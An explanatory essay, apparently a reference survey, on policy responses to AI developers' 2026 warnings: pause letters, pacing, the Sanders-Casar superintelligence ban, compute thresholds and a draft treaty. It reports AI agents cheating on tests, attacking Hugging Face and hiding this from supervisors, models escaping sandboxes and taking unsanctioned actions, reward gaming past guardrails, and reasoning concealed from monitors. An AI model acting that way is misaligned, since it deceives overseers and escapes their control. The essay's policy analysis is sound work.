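# Responses to AI developers' warnings: bans, voluntary restraint and public pressure

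## What the developers warned of in 2026, and the range of responses

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build them, and each tries to stay ahead of the others and of rivals in China. In 2026, people at these companies, including the chief executives, warned publicly that such systems might soon be beyond human control. Responses to their warnings range from a permanent legal ban to the view that no action is needed.

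In late July employees signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures on 29 July. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz soon counted 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outgrow anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. They argued that the world lacks such tools and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

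The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, who would go further than they do, admired this restraint because it let people sign without agreeing on whether the time had come. A signature therefore shows that someone wants a way to slow AI development, but not whether they want to use it now. Most staff did not sign. Andrew Trask's tally, which Mowshowitz reproduces and which takes its headcounts from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

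### The warnings from July to November

That same month, an accident occurred while OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out digital tasks on their own, on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on the tests and, in doing so, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. The three investigators had so much data that they relied on one of the models involved in the hacks to comb through it, and they admitted that they might not have noticed if it had lied. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

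That feeling is not a measurement, and the damage was small, but the incident was not isolated. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) records that Anthropic and Meta reported their own models had escaped from sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which companies test them. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

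On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in most kinds of mental work. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reports that he had spent four months at Anthropic, after earlier work at OpenAI, and had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared what the pressure to race would do later. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what an insider expected, but no evidence of misconduct. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, responded that Coxon was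 correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons for alarm. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei granted that nobody was hurt, but asked readers to imagine a swarm of agents that was more capable and just as misaligned, meaning just as far from doing what its developers intended. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast depends on his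 first reason, because the more capable swarm would be further off if progress were not speeding up.

Amodei also explained why he had thought little of earlier calls for a pause. He had questioned what anyone would do with the extra time, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He argued that researchers now have plenty to study in current models, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

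Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya disagreed. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him accusing Amodei of making a case for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic.

On 24 November the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release the strongest models they had built. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* (2026) summarises two technical worries behind this. The first is that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to game the reward and get round its guardrails. The second is that models increasingly conceal their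 reasoning, so the explanation a human monitor reads may exist only to satisfy the monitor. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anonymous sources are hard to weigh, but the companies conceded a good deal in their replies. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

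Six days later the chief executives warned again. Amodei wrote that everything was happening faster, and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a new model by at least six weeks. In an essay quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, and so there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If they are right, neither solving alignment nor a slowdown meant only to give alignment research time would be enough.

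The warnings could be advertising, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also calling it powerful. That suspicion fits executives better than it fits Coxon, who left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. The stock market evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price on the day of the Axios report, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* (2026), but rose by more than 10% on the day of Amodei's November essay. The claim that AI is speeding up its own development is easier to check, because outsiders have measured it.

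### Recursive self-improvement, and how far it has gone

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) uses the phrase in its strict sense, to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human involved. Nobody has reported this happening. Amodei uses the phrase more loosely, for AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that progress speeds itself up. This can begin while people still run the laboratory.

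METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from mid-August to late October. On 5 November, it published its estimate of how much the company's AI progress had sped up. It used an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number, and compared how fast the index had risen for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR judged that the rate had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but stressed how uncertain that share is.

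Some larger published figures measure other things. Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with him, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. An increase in code produces a smaller increase in a researcher's output, because writing code is only part of the job. The effect on the company's overall progress is smaller still, because experiments also take computing time.

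A doubled pace of progress could hold steady rather than keep rising. A runaway requires each gain in capability to bring a further gain in speed, and the evidence for this is thin. METR saw no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the obstacles changed several times during the work. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The index could mislead in either direction. It covers tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the models' abilities, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, automating more of the research could increase the pace again.

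Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Part of the acceleration shows only in models that Anthropic has not released, and Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, which matters for any scheme that relies on companies to warn of risks from their own work.

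### The Butlerian Jihad

People who want to get rid of advanced AI, and people who mock them, often use a phrase from science fiction. Its history begins with Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist. In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines", in which he supposed that machines evolve as animals do and that people were breeding their own replacements. He wrote, "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2022). Butler developed the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about an imaginary country that had long ago gone through a revolution and destroyed most of its machinery. The narrator finds and translates the book that argued for destroying the machines. People still disagree about how seriously Butler meant the idea, but the computing pioneer Alan Turing cited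 *Erewhon* around 1951 when he wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) takes place thousands of years after the Butlerian Jihad, a war against "thinking machines". Plough's *Maniacal Visions* treats the name as a nod to Butler. The victors left a commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." In Herbert's telling, people had handed their thinking over to machines, which, as one character puts it, "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". The machines themselves had not risen up. According to Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI*, people feared those who designed and controlled the machines more than the machines themselves. A 2002 prequel by Herbert's son and a co-author turned the war into a crusade of the last free humans against the machines. Herbert also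 complained that machines had come to usurp "our sense of beauty" and the judgements people should make for themselves (quoted in Harper's, 2024).

In the story, the rebels destroyed the existing machines and forbade new ones. Most present-day proposals would ban only new systems and leave existing ones running. The choice of rules also depends on whether people fear the machines or their owners. A complete ban would address both fears. Rules that leave a few approved companies in charge might ease the first but worsen the second, which is roughly what Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting.

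The neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed such a ban in earnest in June 2021, in an essay titled "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI". He wanted society to treat AI research as an abomination, as it does the making of human-animal hybrids. A published reply, *A Proposal to ban AI research as “A Sound of Thunder”*, agrees that people should not create abominations, but objects that nobody knows how to tell when an AI is conscious. This objection weakens the case for banning conscious machines, but it does much less to weaken the case for banning very capable ones, since a program could wreck computer networks without feeling anything. The phrase "Butlerian Jihad" now covers much more than Hoel's proposal. Blaze Media's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!* applies it even to calls for air strikes on data centres, and warns that the story tempts people to repeat its mistakes.

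### From destruction to doing nothing

The strictest response is to destroy existing systems or switch them off for good, as the Erewhonians did. It has few advocates outside fiction. After the Axios report, the activist Melanie D'Arrigo called on the companies to "Pull the plug", but it is unclear from that phrase how much she wanted them to shut down.

A ban legally prohibits building or using a technology, with no end date. The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence. A moratorium, or pause, is a halt meant to end on a set date or when a stated condition is met. Coxon suggested a moratorium on improving models' capabilities. The argument for waiting is that AI's benefits will still be there later. The argument against it is that delay would harm people alive now. Amodei gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable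 a few years later.

Binding rules let development continue under conditions enforced by law. In November Amodei asked for such a law, with compulsory risk assessments and a government power to halt a model too powerful to contain. Coordinated pacing means that several companies or countries agree to slow down together, which the July signatories want to make possible. Unilateral restraint means that one developer holds back work or a product although no law requires it and no rival has promised the same. OpenAI did this in August when it slowed the release of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

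Public criticism is meant to shame companies or governments into changing what they do, and it often comes with protests, boycotts, votes and lawsuits. Representative Greg Casar's demand that the worried employees speak directly to the American people is a mild example. Doing nothing leaves the pace of AI development to competition and existing law. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came closest to this when they rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown.

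These responses differ on three points: who decides, whether the halt ends, and what happens to violators.

| Response | Who decides | Does the halt end? | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying existing systems | A government, or a revolution | No | They lose their machines |
| Ban | A legislature, or states by treaty | Only if the law changes | Legal penalties; between states, whatever the treaty provides |
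| Moratorium | A legislature, states, or companies together | Yes, at a date or on a condition | Penalties if a law backs it, otherwise blame |
| Binding rules | A legislature and a regulator | No general halt; a blocked model waits until it passes | Fines or a blocked release |
| Coordinated pacing | Companies or states, by agreement | No halt, only a slower pace | Exposure, if anyone can check; penalties if governments add them |
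| Unilateral restraint | One company | When the company chooses | Nothing beyond embarrassment |
| Public criticism | Whoever gives way to it | No halt unless someone gives way | Lost customers, lost votes, lawsuits |
| Doing nothing | Each company | No halt | Existing law only |

Real proposals can combine several of these responses. Amodei's November plan would have Congress stop developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days, a short moratorium within a set of binding rules. Companies also can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, because some useful forms of coordination, Amodei concedes, are legally difficult and need government support. A company that holds back alone avoids that difficulty but loses time to its competitors. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial, in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more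 than a few months apart.

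## From the 2023 pause letter to the 2026 bill to ban superintelligence

The best-known call to halt AI development is the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published it on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable by outsiders, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. They did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, or anyone to stop work on weaker systems.

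More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed the pause letter, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office. They included Elon Musk, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The count later passed 30,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, declined to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short, and argued in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three colleagues complained that the signatories focused on hypothetical future minds and neglected the harm AI companies were already doing.

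No laboratory paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter, which he thought lacked technical nuance. In May Google told developers that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July, before the six months had passed. Any laboratory that stopped alone would have fallen behind, and no government intervened. Early in 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Dario Amodei said much the same about slowing down. These offers commit them to little as long as nobody can get the others to join.

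### What a pause would be for

Amodei objects that nobody could have used the extra time from a pause in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous models from the ones available that year. He compares studying those models to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Amodei's objection works well against a pause meant for laboratory research on alignment, but the 2023 signatories wanted to use the six months for other work. They wanted the laboratories and outside experts to write shared safety protocols and have independent auditors check them. They also wanted developers to work with lawmakers on regulators, legal liability and public funding for safety research. None of this work required a more capable model to begin. In 2026 Amodei himself is urgently asking for outside evaluators inside the companies and for common safety standards.

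Supporters of a pause can also reply that Amodei's test could delay one forever, because the next model will always have more to teach than the present one, and will also be more dangerous. Amodei avoids this objection by saying that the time has now come, but his reasoning in 2023 gave no way to tell in advance when it would. A trial halt in 2023 would at least have shown whether the laboratories could stop together, at a time when failure would have done little damage.

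Chips keep improving and companies keep buying them while training is on hold, so the first big training run after an early pause could produce a larger jump in capability than anyone would have seen without the pause. This is a better argument against an early pause than the one about bacteria. Limiting how fast training runs may grow would reduce the problem, and the 2023 signatories backed such a limit. They cited OpenAI's statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree on one, and said that time had come. A six-month pause may have been too short for the jump to matter much anyway.

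Amodei still favors continued training over a general halt, but he wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies have spent enough time on each model's safety.

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, about a sentence long. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Bengio and Russell signed again, and so did Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

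The 2023 letter would have stopped work on the next model, while the 2025 statement would have immediately stopped only work that already amounted to developing superintelligence. This difference probably helped the statement attract such varied supporters. The statement also set conditions for ending the prohibition instead of a date, so the prohibition was strictly a moratorium, although it might last for generations.

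Both conditions are loosely defined. The signatories did not name a body to declare that a consensus existed, and "broad" could mean two thirds of AI researchers or nearly all of them. Public buy-in is easier to measure, at least crudely. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute published around the same time, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. An advocacy group paid for the survey and few respondents had probably thought hard about the question, but the margin is wide. The public condition also lets ordinary people veto development even after the scientists are satisfied, a power that no regulator of medicines or aircraft gives them.

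### What Sanders and Casar propose

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

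The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that acquiring and distributing it would also be forbidden. Unlike the prohibition in the 2025 statement, the bill's ban has no conditions for lifting it, so a later Congress would have to pass another law to end it.

The pause would apply to "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define by the amount of computing used in training. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. This is an odd condition for a safety measure, since nobody would have to show that AI had become safer. A president could end the pause early by hiring fast and writing weak rules, and Congress could prolong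 it by refusing to fund the staff.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before starting development and obtain final approval before releasing the model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department, advised by a board of AI experts, would monitor frontier models throughout their existence and could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

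People who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, a term the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to doing business. The government could also seize intellectual property and assets connected with a violation. The United States would seek international agreements against superintelligence and use export controls to hinder its development abroad.

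The sponsors defend the bill partly by citing the companies' own promises. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Meta had promised to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if they could no longer operate their technology safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's office adds that none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour these promises. That is a little harsh on OpenAI, which had slowed the release of Astra in August, though this was far less than halting development.

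Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Groups that share the worry are less united on it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

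Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the November elections (Landes 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Democrats won both chambers, but the new Congress does not sit until January, when unfinished bills lapse and must be reintroduced. Trump would probably veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Casar has begun to argue for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against superintelligence that the campaign group ControlAI drafted. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

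### Which systems the definition would catch

Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of the bill to ban superintelligence, changed their definition of the term within three weeks. Their one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and included systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their press release of the same day instead described systems that "surpass human intelligence". By 23 September, in a release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted, the definition covered only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.

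The wording in the September summary would probably have outlawed products that hundreds of millions of people use. Frontier models can already match an ordinary adult at translating, summarising, programming and answering examination questions, which would normally count as a broad range of tasks. The words about easy modification would have extended the ban to models that anyone can download and retrain. Matching people is also how artificial general intelligence is usually described, and that milestone comes before superintelligence, so the summary set the limit one stage lower than the bill's title implied.

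"Exceeds" and "most domains" are better, but a court would still have to decide which humans to use for comparison. Suppose an official lists 100 kinds of mental work, and a model beats the average adult at 60 of them and the best specialist at five. The model is superintelligent compared with the average adult, but nowhere near it compared with the best specialists. The official could also change the result by changing the list, for example by counting medicine as one domain or as forty. Today's frontier models might well fall under the ban if the standard is the average adult, but they would not if it is the leading expert in each field.

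A system can also meet the sponsors' definition by being able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This criterion describes what people fear, and a system could meet it while being bad at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry. Nobody can test for this ability by letting a model try, so evaluators would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as breaking into networks or evading supervision, and they could disagree about how far those abilities extend. The one-page summary also mentioned "undermining" the US government, which a good propaganda program might manage, but the release of 23 September mentions only overthrowing it.

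Another clause of the bill may matter more. It bans any system that shows a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

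Frontier models of late 2026 have several of these traits. METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but, as Reason points out, the sponsors themselves announced that current models can automate research and hack into computers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors, which is hard to describe as anything but deceiving humans. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and Tom's Guide expects it to spare some existing chatbots. They are right about weaker systems, but the precursor clause would make the strongest ones illegal, however carefully Congress defined superintelligence.

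The sponsors may intend exactly that. Casar has said that the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of people. The department could also have a company remove a forbidden trait and keep the rest of the model, but developers have no dependable way to do this to a general-purpose system. For instance, finding security holes takes largely the same skill whether someone wants to exploit them or repair them.

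### The computing threshold and how it wears away

The pause avoids these arguments by counting the operations used in training. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and Landes gives the same number. A pause on training needs a measure that is available before training starts. Developers can calculate training compute in advance, but they can measure capability only once they have a model to test.

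The usual estimate multiplies three things:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, about two to make the model's prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens has a training compute of 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, which is below the line. Doubling the parameters to 200 billion raises the total to 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. The developer could bring the larger model back under the line by cutting its training text to 8 trillion tokens, which gives 9.6 × 10^24. The smaller model would cross the line with about 17 trillion tokens. Developers already have to choose a model's size and the amount of training text,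 and a legal line would give them a reason to stop just short of it.

By this measure, the 2026 bill is stricter than the 2023 letter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. The 2023 signatories did not ask for a pause on models of that size. Sanders and Casar would pause development at half that amount of computing. There is some reason for the lower threshold, because the same amount of computing now produces a much better model.

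That improvement also makes the threshold less effective over time. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This is a third of the threshold and about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, yet V3 was at least as capable as GPT-4. At that rate, the computing needed for a given capability halved about every eight months. Researchers at Epoch AI reached the same figure in 2024 from a much larger set of language models, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

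If that rate continues, a capability that takes 8 × 10^25 operations to train today will take 10^25 in two years, after three halvings. From then on, a developer could reproduce it without triggering the pause. If the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic applied to efficiency too, this would take about one year. Developers can also improve a model without adding much to its training compute, by training a small model on the outputs of a large one or by letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

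Legislators could keep lowering the computing threshold, but it would then cover more and more universities and small companies. They could instead let officials revise it. Josh Hawley's Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), starts with a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and allows a cabinet secretary to propose a new definition by rule. This keeps the law up to date but makes it less predictable. Sanders and Casar have a partial answer, since their ban on superintelligence and its precursors applies at any amount of computing. A very efficient model might not be covered by the pause but still be illegal, and its developer might not find out until after training it.

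### The case for a ban, and what opponents say

The argument for banning superintelligence rests on four premises: it could cause a catastrophe, nobody has proved that they can control it, there may be no second chance after a failure, and most of the people at risk have not consented. Critics have objected to each premise, and some of their objections apply more strongly to a permanent ban than to a pause.

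Few participants now deny that a catastrophe is possible. Sanders compares the danger to Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and Scholz to the end of humanity. The strongest objection to a ban is that it would give up some of AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth, and he mentions surviving an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Casar replies that he wants medical breakthroughs too and that most AI would remain legal. But Amodei expects the most capable general systems to do this work, and the bill would stop those systems first.

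About 62 million people die each year out of 8.2 billion, or 0.75%. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would end all these deaths the day it arrived. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would then be justified if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a year of safety research would cut it to 8% should want the delay. Under a permanent ban, however, the deaths would continue every year. If the risk of extinction were 10%, they would outnumber the expected deaths avoided by the ban after about 13 years. On these assumptions, a delay of a few years is much easier to justify than a permanent ban. Counting future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing, greatly strengthens the case for a ban, as does any doubt that superintelligence would cure everything.

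Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, takes a similar position. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps lasting several years, and he wants a federal AI agency. He opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral, arguing that other countries would go ahead if the US acted alone.

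Sanders bases his claim that control is unproven on the companies' own statements. If their leaders admit that they are losing control, he says, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. The Hugging Face attack supports his argument, and by his office's account OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Opponents answer that people learn to control a technology by working with it, and that a ban with such vague definitions would stop that learning as well as the dangerous work. The usual reply is that researchers can study existing models, but Reason reports that the bill's ban on systems with precursor traits covers possessing and funding them as well as developing them. Read literally, it would take away the models that Amodei calls an almost endless gold mine for safety research. Congress could solve this by exempting supervised research, which would make the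 bill considerably stronger.

The claim that there may be no second chance explains why the sponsors would punish people before any harm occurs. Most criminal laws can be enforced after someone is harmed, but a law against an irreversible disaster has to deter people the first time. Opponents can point out that disasters often follow warnings, such as the Hugging Face attack, and that developers may get several more chances to correct their mistakes without great harm. That may be true, but nobody knows which warning will be the last, and faster progress leaves less time to act on each one.

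Prison is harder to defend. The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and Tom's Guide says they cover company decision-makers and individuals working without a company. In American law a person is usually reckless when he knows of a serious risk and ignores it, so an honest surprise in training should not lead to jail. Yet a researcher could know that a model might gain a forbidden trait and have no idea whether an official would agree that it had. American courts can strike down criminal laws too vague for ordinary people to understand. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak on this point, because a prosecutor can show a jury a quantity of enriched uranium. Rules from the new department and advance approval of plans would remove some of the uncertainty. It would be fairer to jail people for training without a licence or lying to inspectors, both of which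 a court can establish, than for guessing wrongly about what a model would be able to do.

Consent is the most political of the four premises. Sanders does not want "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" to decide the future of humanity, and Casar complains that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". But someone dying of a disease that AI might cure has not consented to a ban either. Neither building superintelligence nor banning it can have everyone's consent, so the best available substitute is a decision by elected representatives, and a bill in Congress is at least an attempt to get one.

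The bill would also transfer much power from the companies to the state. One department would decide who may build advanced AI, approve each model, disable systems and enforce a law under which companies could lose their property and be dissolved. Casar responds that letting firms set rules according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". He is right that governments license aircraft and medicines without becoming tyrannies. But licensing AI would also mean controlling a technology that could give its owner military and political power, and the president would choose the head of the department. In the week that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. A department under him might enforce the ban half-heartedly or spare the companies he favoured.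 The sponsors could limit that danger with fixed terms for officials, published decisions and appeals to the courts, but no domestic safeguard would bind a foreign government that wanted to build superintelligence first.

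## A treaty against superintelligence, and whether states would keep it

If the United States halted AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the American leaders in about six months, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If both countries stopped but others continued, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and want a worldwide halt that could last for decades. They admit that the political will for their draft treaty does not exist, but its fifteen articles show what a halt would involve in practice.

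### What the draft treaty requires

The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. The council would act only when all its members agreed. Below it, a technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

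The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a definition similar to one of the criteria in the Sanders-Casar bill. Inspectors would rarely have to apply it, because the treaty would treat any unauthorised development beyond its numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

The main limits are on training compute. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer's government would have to submit the code and data in advance, and an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to give written permission. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 operations. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, and between 50 and 100 models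 had passed it by mid-2025. The proposal sets it low because training methods keep improving, and would allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

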